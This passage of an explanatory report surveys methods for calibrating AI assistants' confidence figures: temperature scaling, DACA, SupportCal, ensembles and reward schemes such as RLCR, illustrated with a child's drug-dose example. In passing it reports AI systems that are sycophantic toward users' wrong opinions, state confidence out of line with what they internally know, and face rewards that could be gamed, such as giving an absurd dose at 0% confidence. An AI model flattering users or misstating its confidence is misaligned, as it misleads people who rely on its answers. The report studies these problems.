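To find T, the developer needs questions with known answers. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) sets out the procedure, which is to choose the T that minimises the total log loss,

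−Σ ln p(correct answer to question n)

where the sum runs over the labelled questions. Imagine 100 questions that all have the raw scores in the table. If the top option turns out to be right 58 times, and the others 21, 13 and 8 times, the best temperature is 2. If the top option is right 83 times, and the others 11, 4 and 2 times, the best temperature is 1 and the model needed no correction.

Temperature scaling does little for discrimination. It doesn't change the order of the options within a question, and it can change the order of the confidence figures across questions only when the scores are spread differently among the options. For example, when T rises from 1 to 2, a question with scores of 2.2, 0, 0 and 0 goes from 75% to 50%, while one with scores of 1, 0, −10 and −10 goes from 73% to 62%. The second figure falls less because the top option has only one close competitor. Such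 reversals could help or hurt discrimination, and T isn't chosen to produce them. If the assistant is as confident in its wrong doses as in its right ones, a higher temperature will lower its confidence in both.

### Isotonic regression

A single number may be too crude if the assistant is overconfident at 95% but accurate at 60%. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower chance of being right. The developer takes a set of marked answers and finds the non-decreasing function f that minimises

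Σ (f(s_n) − Z_n)²

where s_n is the original confidence in answer n, and Z_n is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose that an assistant's answers come in four equal groups with confidence of 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, and that the groups are right 30%, 20%, 40% and 50% of the time. The first two groups are in the wrong order, so the method merges them at 25%. The display would then show 25%, 25%, 40% and 50%. Unlike temperature scaling, this works on any score, including an average of token probabilities or a percentage that the assistant wrote itself.

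Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, tested this correction on the confidence percentages that five models wrote when asked. They used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on which the models' accuracy ranged from 8.5% to 19.6%. They fitted the correction on 1,000 questions and tested it on another 1,000. The ECE ranged from 60.7% to 88.6% before the correction (0.607 to 0.886 on the scale used so far) and from 1.5% to 6.0% after it.

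The paper also measured whether the figures would help someone decide when to accept an answer. In its scoring scheme, a person accepts an answer if the confidence is at least t. Accepting a right answer earns 1 point, accepting a wrong one costs t ÷ (1 − t), and ignoring the answer earns nothing. A person who demands 90% confidence therefore loses 9 points for each wrong answer accepted. Averaged over all values of t from 0 to 1, an answer with confidence s contributes

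s if it is right, and s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong.

A wrong answer given with 60% confidence loses about 0.3 points, and one given with 99% confidence loses about 3.6. Before the correction, the five models' average scores ranged from −3.86 to −0.66, so a person would have done better by ignoring them. After the correction, the scores ranged from about 0 to 0.026.

Ignoring every answer also scores zero, so the correction removed the harm without adding much benefit. Llama 3.3 answered about 19% of the questions correctly, and labelling every answer "19%" would score 0.19 + 0.81 × ln(0.81), or about 0.02. The corrected figures scored 0.024, so they were hardly more useful than a notice telling users how often the model is right overall. Such a notice would still help someone who had been seeing "95%", but it wouldn't help them tell which answers were right.

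The correction needed little data. With one of the models, GPT-oss-120B, 50 marked answers gave an ECE of 6.3%, compared with 6.0% for 1,000. With 25 it rose to 13.7%, and with 10 to 23.9%. With 100 it was 9.3%, worse than with 50, so chance clearly plays a part at this size. Even so, these results weaken one of the main arguments for base-model confidence, that labelled questions are too expensive to collect. A hospital pharmacist could probably mark 50 answers about children's doses in a day. Wu and colleagues add the condition that the marked answers must be to questions like those people will actually ask.

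### When the questions change

Tan and colleagues included labelled temperature scaling in their tests of BaseCal, the method that scores the assistant's answer with the base model. They fitted a temperature on the whole training set of each dataset and tested it on other questions from the same dataset. Averaged over the three assistants, the ECE was as follows:

| Dataset | Temperature scaling with labels | BaseCal-ReEval, without labels |
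|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.047 | 0.057 |
| WebQuestions | 0.078 | 0.181 |
| SQuAD | 0.082 | 0.277 |
| Natural Questions | 0.084 | 0.264 |
| MMLU | 0.143 | 0.041 |
| All five | 0.087 | 0.164 |

Temperature scaling had the lower error in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Its advantage was largest on the hard datasets, where base-model confidence was far too high and the developer could use the labels to measure the excess.

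The exception is MMLU, the multiple-choice test, where temperature scaling worked well for Llama but left ECEs of 0.226 for Qwen and 0.171 for Olmo. Those two failures probably came from how the team fitted the temperature, or from a difference between the training and test questions. DACA, which also adjusts only a temperature but uses no labels, achieved ECEs of 0.070 for Qwen and 0.056 for Olmo, so better temperatures were available.

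The team then fitted each method on one of the four written-answer datasets and tested it on the others. The ECE of temperature scaling rose by an average of 0.0886, and by as much as 0.2164. The ECE of BaseCal-Proj, which uses a learned map, fell by an average of 0.0005. Tan and colleagues explain that the fitted temperature depends on how often the assistant is right on the training questions, and that accuracy differs widely between datasets. The learned map is trained without information about which answers are right, so it cannot adapt to the accuracy of one dataset.

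In the four-option example, a developer who fits the temperature on easy questions might find that T = 1 is correct, because the top option is right 83% of the time. If the assistant then gets harder questions with the same raw scores and answers 58% of them correctly, the display will still show 83%. The opposite mistake, fitting on hard questions and showing 58% on easy ones, is usually less dangerous, though it could lead a parent to distrust a correct dose.

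But a steadier method can still be less accurate. In the same-dataset tests on Llama, the average ECE over the four written-answer datasets was 0.063 for temperature scaling and 0.203 for BaseCal-Proj. Adding 0.089 to the first figure gives about 0.15, still below 0.203. This rough sum hides the bad cases, but it suggests that a temperature borrowed from another dataset often does no worse than a base-model score. The stronger argument for the learned map is that its error is easier to predict. A developer who has measured it on several kinds of question has some idea of what to expect on the next, whereas a borrowed temperature might be nearly right or off by 20 points.

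A developer could fit a separate temperature for each field, using marked questions on topics such as drug doses and housing law. The software would then have to recognise the field of each question. A question about whether a tenant can be evicted while in hospital might be given either the legal or the medical temperature, and a question from a field the developer never thought of would be given a temperature fitted to a different field.

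### Setting the temperature without labels

A developer can fit the temperature to a base model's probabilities instead of to labels. Suppose the assistant's raw scores are again 4, 2, 1 and 0, and the base model gives the four options 58%, 21%, 13% and 8%. A temperature of 2 makes the assistant's probabilities match the base model's. If the base model is well calibrated, the developer would have found roughly the same temperature with labels.

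With many questions no single temperature matches them all, so the developer minimises the average mismatch. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p_i is the base model's probability for option i and q_i(T) is the assistant's probability at temperature T, the divergence for one question is

Σ p_i × ln(p_i ÷ q_i(T))

This measure is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. It can be calculated without knowing which option is right.

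The trouble comes from disagreement cases, where the two models prefer different options. Suppose the assistant's scores are 4, 2, 1 and 0, but the base model gives the options 10%, 15%, 60% and 15%. At any temperature, the assistant gives the first option more than 25%, while the base model gives it only 10%. Raising the temperature brings the assistant's figure down towards 25%, and the match keeps improving however high the temperature goes. The best temperature for this question is therefore infinite, where all four options get 25%. One such question among many has little effect on the shared temperature, but enough of them raise it far too high, and the display then shows low confidence in answers that are mostly right.

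*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, the paper that introduced DACA in May 2025, slightly overstates when the best temperature is infinite. It says this happens whenever the base model gives the assistant's choice less than 1 ÷ k. According to the analysis in SupportCal, a later method, a question has a finite best temperature exactly when the average of the assistant's raw scores, weighted by the base model's probabilities, is higher than their plain average. In the example above, the weighted average is 1.3 and the plain average is 1.75, so no finite best temperature exists. But if the raw scores are 4, 3, 0 and 0, and the base model gives those answers 20%, 70%, 5% and 5%, the weighted average is 2.9, which is above the plain average of 1.75. The best temperature is then about 2.5, even though the base model gives the assistant's choice less than 25%.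 The two models do not contradict each other sharply here, because the assistant's second choice was the base model's first. The paper's general point still holds, because sharp contradictions do push the temperature up.

Disagreement causes a second problem, which would remain even if the temperature behaved well. The base model's confidence describes its own answer. Suppose the two models disagree on 30% of questions, and that on those questions the base model is right 30% of the time and the assistant 50%. If the assistant's average confidence exactly matches that of a perfectly calibrated base model, it falls short of the assistant's accuracy by

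0.30 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.06

or 6 percentage points. Proposition 3.2 of the DACA paper expresses this idea, but the printed formula contains a slip. It takes the average difference in accuracy over all the questions and then multiplies by the disagreement rate. On questions where the models agree, their accuracy is the same and the difference is zero, so an average over all questions already reflects how rare disagreement is. The printed formula would count the rate twice and give 1.8 points in this example. The multiplication makes sense only if the average runs over disagreement cases alone.

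With DACA, the developer runs the base model and the assistant on a set of unlabelled questions and fits the temperature only to those on which both choose the same option. The assistant then uses that temperature for every question, including those on which the base model would have disagreed.

On MMLU, this worked about as well as using labels. For Gemma 3 12B, the average ECE over the 57 subjects fell from 23.7% to 8.6%, compared with 9.7% for temperature scaling with a small labelled set in each subject. DACA had the lower error for three of the four models in the paper's main comparison. It also worked after different kinds of post-training. On medical exam questions, it reduced the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 14.9% to 4.6% for the version with instruction tuning alone, and from about 25% to between 5% and 6% for the versions with preference training or further reinforcement learning.

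OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's base model, so the researchers used Gemma 3 12B, an open base model from Google, to choose the temperature. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams, this reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 21.23% to 6.99%. Using an open base model from Meta instead gave 7.98%, and using one from Alibaba gave 7.82%.

DACA partly answers the worry that an unrelated, weaker model would cast doubt on a closed assistant's correct answers, because it uses the outside model only to choose one number, the temperature, and only from questions on which the two models agree. An outside developer could therefore use DACA with any assistant whose interface returns the probabilities of the answer options, but not every company's interface does.

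Leaving out disagreement cases also creates a problem, because the remaining questions are not typical. When a strong assistant and a weaker base model agree, their answer is more likely to be right than the base model's confidence implies, so the fitted temperature may be a little too high for those questions. It may be too low when they disagree, because the assistant is probably less reliable than usual in those cases. The two errors could cancel in an average such as the ECE but still affect individual users. A parent whose question is a disagreement case would see no sign of the disagreement. The display might show 58% beside the assistant's dose when the base model gave that dose 10%.

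DACA also depends on both models choosing from the same short list of answers. For free-text answers, Tan and colleagues ask each model whether the assistant's answer is correct, yes or no, and count matching replies as agreement. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, this reduced the ECE of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 31.0% to 5.2%. They still regard DACA as a method for multiple-choice questions, because two models rarely produce identical wording in free text.

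### Weighting disagreement instead of excluding it

SupportCal, published in September 2026, questions whether all disagreement cases are harmful. In its tests, the median disagreement rate was 28.9% on MedMCQA and 46.7% on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, so DACA would discard nearly half of MathQA. When Luo and colleagues restored disagreement cases at full weight, the ECE fell until roughly 40% to 60% of them were back, then rose again.

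SupportCal gives each disagreement case a weight between 0 and 1, which depends on how sharply the base model contradicts the assistant. The first part of the weight is a ratio:

support = base model's probability for the assistant's answer ÷ its probability for its own favourite

If the base model gives 40% to the assistant's option and 45% to its own, the support is 0.89, nearly a tie. If it gives 10% and 60%, the support is 0.17. The method then computes the same ratio for a few other base models of similar size and averages them. The weight is the support multiplied by this average. If the average is 0.9 in the first example and 0.3 in the second, the weights are 0.80 and 0.05. Questions on which the assistant and its own base model agree keep a weight of 1.

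SupportCal had an average ECE of 5.07 percentage points on MedMCQA across 12 assistants, compared with 6.65 for DACA. On MathQA, across seven assistants, SupportCal averaged 5.70 and DACA 7.79. SupportCal had a lower ECE than DACA for every assistant on MedMCQA, but about a third of the total gain came from one small model, Gemma 3 4B, whose ECE fell from 9.2 to 2.9 points. Llama 3 8B's ECE fell from 3.0 to 2.8.

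A user would hardly notice most of these gains. Without any correction, the average ECE on MedMCQA was 31.9 points, of which DACA had already removed 25. The improvement is interesting mainly because it implies that a base model's second choice carries useful information in disagreement cases.

SupportCal compares every combination of the other base models and picks the combination that gives the most support, on average, to the assistant's answers in the disagreement cases. This seems to work for setting a temperature, where the danger is giving too much weight to contradictions. It would be a poor way to choose second opinions for a display, because users would reasonably take agreement among the models as independent evidence, even though the models were chosen for supporting the assistant's answers.

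The method also applies only to tasks with a fixed list of answers, and it works better on some of these than others. In a test on classifying the sentiment of tweets, it reduced the average ECE from 16.6 to 15.1 points, which is still a large error.

### Ensembles

Temperature scaling and similar methods mostly adjust the level of confidence, so they can't do much for an assistant that is equally confident in right and wrong answers. An ensemble can add information by combining several predictions for the same question and treating disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. The predictions may come from repeated samples, different prompts, different models, or versions of the same model.

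The best-known method based on repeated samples is semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023. It groups the samples by meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues do. If p(c) is the share of answers in group c, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

When all ten answers give the same dose, H is zero. If six give 300 mg, three give 200 mg and one gives 500 mg, H is about 0.90. If all ten are different, H reaches its maximum of ln(10), or about 2.30.

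Entropy measures the spread of answers to a question, not the probability of any particular answer. In the example it would be 0.90 whether the assistant showed the user 300 mg or 500 mg. It would be better to display the share of samples that match the answer on the screen, or to use marked answers to convert the entropy into a probability. Tan and colleagues rescaled semantic entropy to run from 0 to 1 and used it as a confidence score for their three assistants. The score's average ECE was 0.357, hardly better than the 0.370 of the assistants' own token probabilities. The test is rather harsh, since semantic entropy was designed to detect errors and not to serve as a percentage, but a user shown that percentage would have been badly misled.

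Prompt ensembling means asking a model the same question in different ways. For multiple-choice questions, a method called CAPE changes the order of the options and averages the results. If an assistant gives a dose a 90% probability when it is option A or B but 50% when it is C or D, part of its confidence comes from the position, and the average of 70% is a fairer figure. In Luo and colleagues' tests, CAPE reduced the average ECE from 31.9 to 18.0 points on MedMCQA and from 26.4 to 7.5 on MathQA, where it did slightly better than DACA. Ordinary users rarely supply a list of options, so a chatbot would have to rephrase the question instead, and there is less reason to expect the same benefit from that.

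Combining different models is attractive because they may not make the same mistakes. The simplest method is to average the probabilities they give to the assistant's answer, so that 90%, 70% and 20% become 60%. But the average of calibrated probabilities isn't always calibrated. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right before any model is consulted, and two calibrated models each give it 80%. If they base this on independent evidence, the odds multiply to 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, and the answer has a 94% chance of being right. If they learned it from the same web pages, the second model adds nothing and 80% is correct. Language models learn from overlapping text, so the correct figure is presumably between 80% and 94%, and the developer would need answers marked right or wrong to find it.

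There is a little evidence that using other models' outputs helps, at least in setting a temperature. Luo and colleagues tested a version of SupportCal whose weights came only from the assistant's own base model. For Yi 1.5 9B on MedMCQA, this gave an ECE of 3.8 points, worse than DACA's 2.7. Adding two other base models lowered it to 2.3. They chose this and a few similar cases to illustrate the benefit, so the benefit may be smaller in general.

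A developer can also average the models' weights, the numbers inside the networks, instead of their outputs. If the base model has weights θ_base and the assistant θ_tuned, the mixed model has

θ = (1 − λ) × θ_base + λ × θ_tuned

where λ runs from 0 for the base model to 1 for the assistant. The hope is that an intermediate value keeps most of the assistant's helpfulness and recovers some of the base model's calibration. Unlike temperature scaling, this changes the answers as well as the confidence, so the developer would have to test the mixed model again for accuracy and safety. Alternatively, the mixed model could score answers that the original assistant wrote. Whether either works for questions about drug doses is something the developer would have to measure, since averaging two sets of weights doesn't in general average their predictions.

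### Errors that repeat

Repeated sampling can reveal an error only if the assistant sometimes gives a different answer. Huang and colleagues tested this in September 2026 on false answers that tuned models had assigned at least 95% probability. They asked each question ten more times with moderate randomness, and in 68.4% of cases the model kept repeating the same false answer. A display based on agreement among samples would show high confidence in these false answers, which are the ones users most need a warning about.

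They also found that semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well in base models, with an AUROC of 0.78, but only about as well as a coin toss in tuned models, with an AUROC of 0.51. Voting among repeated samples did little better as a remedy. For Llama 3 8B, it removed only 6.8% of the confident errors while keeping 97.4% of the right answers.

These results seem to conflict with the AUROC of 0.894 that Zollo and colleagues found for agreement among samples. One likely reason is that their models wrote out their reasoning, so samples could follow different steps and sometimes reach different answers. The models in Huang's tests answered briefly and directly, and for the sampled errors, the model's probabilities left very little room for variation. Agreement among samples may therefore be a good signal when an assistant reasons at length but nearly useless when it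 answers directly.

The gap between 0.78 and 0.51 supports taking the samples from the base model, as the sampling version of the first position does. It also limits what a corrected score can achieve. If an assistant's own samples and probabilities look the same for right and wrong answers, isotonic regression can at best replace "97%" with the assistant's average accuracy on such answers. Separating right answers from wrong ones more reliably requires information from elsewhere, such as the base model, another company's model or a source the assistant looks up.

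### Cost per answer

The methods differ greatly in what they add to the cost of each answer:

| Method | Preparation | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Marked answers in each field | One division per raw score |
| Isotonic regression | Marked answers in each field | Looking up one value |
| DACA | One run of the base model on unlabelled questions | One division per raw score |
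| SupportCal | The same, with several base models | One division per raw score |
| BaseCal-Proj | Fitting the map on unlabelled questions | One matrix multiplication and an output layer at each token |
| BaseCal-ReEval | None | One pass of the base model over the finished answer |
| Reordering four options | None | Three more runs of the assistant |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | None | Ten more answers, and sorting them by meaning |
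| Averaging several models | Marked answers, if the average needs correcting | One run of each extra model |
| Averaging weights | Building and testing the mixed model | None, if it replaces the assistant |

Semantic entropy requires far more computation than the other methods. If an answer has 100 tokens, the assistant has to write about 1,000 more to produce ten more samples. If the software checks every pair of samples to see whether they mean the same thing, it makes 45 comparisons. For an assistant that reasons for several thousand tokens before replying, either the user would wait longer or the provider would have to run the samples in parallel on more hardware.

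A fitted temperature takes almost no computation to use, but it applies only to the model the developer fitted it for. Suppose a company covers 20 fields with 50 marked answers in each. Every time it updates the assistant, specialists must mark up to 1,000 new answers, unless software can check them against fixed answer keys. With DACA, the company would only need to run the new assistant on the old questions and refit the temperature, as long as the base model stays the same. For an assistant that changes every few weeks, avoiding repeated marking may be a better reason to use the base model than any difference in accuracy.

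## The case for training the assistant to state its own confidence

A percentage displayed beside an answer can conflict with it. If the assistant tells a parent "Give 300 mg" and the display shows 10%, the parent has to decide which to believe without an explanation for the mismatch. An assistant that states its own confidence can include the doubt in its answer: "I'm about 60% sure that the rule is 15 mg per kilogram, which would make it 300 mg for your child. Please check the rule on the package first."

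This tells the parent what to look up, which a score for the final dose could not do. The assistant can also report what it found while working, such as two hospital websites with different rules. A base model would need the same pages to take that into account, and its scores worked badly for answers that followed long reasoning. Stating uncertainty also fits the published guidelines in which OpenAI and Anthropic ask their models to be honest about it.

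Asking a model to state its confidence is also practical. As ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*, anyone can do it, even when the model's developer withholds token probabilities. The method needs no second model or repeated sampling.

The assistant's own token probabilities are a poor substitute for stated confidence once it reasons before answering. Damani, Puri and colleagues (*Beyond Binary Rewards*, 2025) averaged the probabilities of the answer tokens in a reasoning model and got an ECE of 0.36. They explain that the model usually settles on an answer during its reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so the dose is 300 mg", the model will give "300" a probability near 1 in the answer, however doubtful the reasoning was.

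### Early results

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence in each answer, such as "90%" or "high". Its stated confidence was well calibrated on mathematics tasks, and stayed moderately calibrated when the questions differed from those in training. It also tracked the uncertainty in the model's own answers, so the model was doing more than imitating human examples.

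A year later, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tried five chat assistants without any extra training. They compared the confidence that each assistant wrote with the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. They also tried asking for four guesses, each with a probability, and using the most probable one. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, the calibration errors were:

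| Assistant | Share of ten samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Asking for one guess helped three of the assistants a little and hurt the other two, but asking for four helped all five a lot. This may be because an assistant that has to list 200 mg and 500 mg as alternatives to 300 mg is less likely to put 95% on 300 mg. Psychologists have seen a similar effect in people who consider alternatives before they answer. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, even GPT-4 with four guesses had an error of 0.198.

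These results show that post-training can damage an assistant's probabilities and still leave it able to state a more reasonable number. They don't show that stated confidence is better than a base model's probability, because the comparison was with the tuned assistant's own samples.

### Reward models prefer confident wording

Ordinary preference training works against this ability, because the reward models that score replies tend to give confident ones higher scores. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on two copies of the same response, one ending with a stated confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10 and the other with 0 to 3. For the better responses in a standard benchmark, one reward model scored the confident copy higher 2,884 times and the unconfident copy higher 89 times. For the worse responses, it still scored the confident copy higher,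 by 2,598 to 374.

The reward model's preference for high stated confidence often outweighed the quality of the response. When neither response stated a confidence, it chose the better one 2,737 times and the worse one 231 times. When the worse response stated high confidence and the better one stated low confidence, it chose the worse one 1,754 times and the better one 1,198 times. A second reward model, made with DPO, had a weaker preference for confidence (1,780 to 1,205 in favor of the better responses).

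Leng and colleagues propose two corrections. One is to train the reward model further, so that it prefers high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score. If r is the score of the response with the confidence removed, m is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, the assistant receives

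r + 2 × (r − m) × (s − 0.5)

A response that scores one point above average gains 0.8 if the assistant states 90%. A response one point below average loses 0.8.

Neither correction requires answers marked right or wrong, but both depend on the reward model's scores, which may not reflect whether an answer is true. The second also rewards extremes, because its adjustment is linear in s. The assistant does best to state 100% if it expects an above-average score and 0% otherwise, so it has no reason to state 60%.

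For Llama 3 8B answering directly, the score adjustment reduced the ECE on common-sense questions from 0.173 to 0.046. On four professional subjects from MMLU, which are closer to high-stakes questions, it reduced the ECE only from 0.41 to 0.33, and the AUROC was 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

### Rewarding the true probability

If the developer has questions with known answers, a proper scoring rule can reward the correct number directly. Damani and colleagues call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, gives an answer, considers how uncertain it is, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

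1 − (q − 1)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong.

This is one point for a right answer, minus the squared error that the Brier score uses. Suppose the assistant's dose has a 60% chance of being right. Its expected reward is then

0.6 × (1 − (q − 1)²) − 0.4 × q²

| Stated confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 |
| 30% | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0.20 |

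If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the assistant does best by stating 60%. In general, if an answer has probability p of being right and the assistant states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero only when q equals p, so stating the true probability is always best. The first term grows with p, so the assistant should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

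The reward must include the point for a right answer. With the Brier penalty alone, an assistant that honestly stated 60% confidence would earn −0.24 on average, while one that deliberately gave an absurd dose and stated 0% would earn zero. Even with the point, if log loss replaced the Brier penalty, the honest answer would earn an average of 0.6 − 0.67, or about −0.07, and the absurd dose would again earn more. Damani and colleagues prove that adding the point works with the Brier penalty and with other proper scoring rules whose penalty has a suitable upper limit.

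They trained a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters on HotpotQA, where the model must combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. This resembles a web search that misses the relevant page, so it is a fair test of whether a stated confidence can take account of missing documents. They then tested the model on six other datasets, covering trivia, science and mathematics:

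| Source of the confidence | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other six | AUROC, other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, after ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Average probability of the answer tokens | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Separate model trained to predict correctness | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Stated, after RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

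RLCR was almost as accurate as ordinary reinforcement learning on HotpotQA (62.1% against 63.0%) and slightly more accurate on the other datasets (56.2% against 53.9%). The AUROC results are at least as encouraging as the ECE results, because the model's stated confidence didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones after ordinary training but helped somewhat after RLCR, even on unfamiliar questions.

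But an ECE of 0.21 is still large. On unfamiliar questions, when the model gave different answers to the same question over several attempts, its confidence in those answers often added up to more than 100%. Like temperature scaling, RLCR works less well when the questions change.

Much of the gain came from the reward. Telling the ordinary model to consider its uncertainty before stating a number reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. With RLCR but no written analysis of uncertainty, the ECE was 0.09. That version wrote 113 tokens per answer, compared with 249 for full RLCR and 92 for the ordinary model, so a developer who cares about speed can keep most of the benefit with few extra tokens. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for a right answer, and has the model state its confidence during its reasoning.

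### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

RLCR's best outcome is a model that is both accurate and calibrated, but training may not get there smoothly. Right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so a training step that makes right responses more common also raises the model's average confidence. If the model is overconfident, its average confidence needs to fall. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves that in this case, improving accuracy and improving calibration require opposing changes to the model.

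The DCPO method splits each response at a marker, with the reasoning and answer before it and the stated confidence after it. Training adjusts the tokens in the first part based only on whether the answer is right, and those in the second based only on how accurate the stated confidence is.

To score the model's stated confidence, the software has the model attempt each question eight times. The target confidence for each attempt is a weighted average of the share of the eight attempts that were right and the result of that attempt, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If five of the eight were right and the two parts have equal weight, the target is 0.81 for a right attempt and 0.31 for a wrong one. The reward falls with the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target.

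The theory has a gap here. The paper's proof that confidence will match accuracy assumes a proper scoring rule, and absolute distance isn't one. In the example, a model that couldn't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones would earn the most by stating 81% every time, although only 62.5% were right. The evidence for the method therefore has to come from the experiments. On five sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B had these averages when it stated its confidence:

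| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO's main advantage over RLCR is a gain of 4.3 percentage points in accuracy, while their calibration is nearly the same. Ma and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. It is unclear whether RLCR would also reduce accuracy on questions about drug doses, since Damani and colleagues saw almost no reduction on HotpotQA.

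### Long answers

These rewards don't apply directly to a reply with ten claims, because such a reply can be partly right. One approach rewards the assistant for how well a reader can forecast after reading the reply. The developer chooses a question that the reply bears on, such as whether the daily maximum is 1,200 mg, and gives the reply to a reader, usually a second language model. The reader puts a probability on each possible answer, and a proper scoring rule turns that forecast into the assistant's reward. If the reader takes "probably 1,200 mg" to mean 70%, the assistant gets the highest reward by using "probably" for claims that are right about 70% of the time.

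The assistant can then qualify one sentence and state the next plainly, as a pharmacist would. The weak point is that the simulated reader may not understand the words as parents do. Tian and colleagues had assistants choose phrases such as "likely" and "almost certain", and converted them to percentages using a survey of 123 people. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.241 with the survey's percentages and 0.082 with percentages fitted to how often GPT-4 was right when it used each phrase. GPT-4 used the phrases fairly consistently, but not with the meanings that people in the survey gave them. Only experiments on people can show what readers infer from an assistant's wording.

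### Is the number just more text?

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a stated confidence is only generated text, because a model learns how people express confidence and not how often they are right when they do. Plenty of evidence supports this claim for models without special training. Qwen3-8B, for example, had an ECE of 0.435 in the table above, and the five models that Wu and colleagues tested on obscure facts did worse. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the open model Llama 4 Maverick stated an average confidence of 87.5% and was right 58.3% of the time.

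The objection is weaker against a model trained with a scoring rule, because the reward depends on whether the answers were right. The model therefore learns how often it is right, at least on the training questions.

A related worry is that a model may have better information than it writes down. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studied an eight-billion-parameter model that predicts events. Predictions it gave 93% came true 70% of the time, and those it gave 75% came true 44% of the time. A small predictor that read the model's internal state had an expected calibration error of 0.044, while the stated figures had an error of 0.093. Both were equally good at separating predictions that came true from those that didn't, with AUROCs of about 0.76, so the stated figures contained the same information on a distorted scale. A developer could correct the scale using answers already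 marked right or wrong, or have software put the predictor's figure into the assistant's sentence. The user would still get a single message, but the number would no longer be the assistant's own.

### When the user has an opinion

The confidence an assistant states depends on the whole conversation, including what the user believes. Suppose the parent writes, "I'm pretty sure it's 500 mg." The assistant might agree, or it might keep to 300 mg but lower its confidence from 80% to 50%. Researchers call excessive agreement with users sycophancy.

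Sycophancy clearly affects models' answers. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with users' incorrect opinions 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. There is much less evidence about its effect on confidence. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) observes that earlier studies mostly used a model's uncertainty to predict whether it would change its answer, and seldom tested whether a user's belief makes a model less certain of a correct answer.

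It may also be reasonable for an assistant's confidence to shift when a user states an opinion. *BASIL* (2025) argues that a user's belief can count as evidence. If a pharmacist says 500 mg, for example, the assistant should probably become less sure of 300 mg. But a model that treated opinions as evidence would presumably give more weight to experts. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, describing the user as a beginner or an advanced expert changed no model's rate of agreement by more than 4.4 points, which looks more like deference than weighing evidence.

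*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether training a model to be agreeable also ruins its calibration. Sahoo rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for using confident language. On 1,000 MMLU questions, the model's expected calibration error rose from 0.097 to 0.103. A difference that small could easily be chance (p = 0.38), so the experiment doesn't show the collapse in the paper's title. It also measured the probabilities of the answer options, not stated confidence, so it isn't evidence that sycophancy training makes stated confidence shift toward the user's opinion, although that is plausible.

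A score from outside the conversation has an advantage here, because software can compute it from the question and answer, leaving out the parent's remark. A developer could get a similar benefit by asking a fresh copy of the assistant how likely the answer is to be right.

### How well the leading models do

The leading models of 2026 are much better at stating their confidence than the small open models, though not on every task. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 new multiple-choice questions. These covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact wording of books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

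Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. Its stated confidence levels scored better than 0.143, the score for labelling every answer "82.7%", so they helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four kinds of question, which is safer than overconfidence when the question is about a drug dose.

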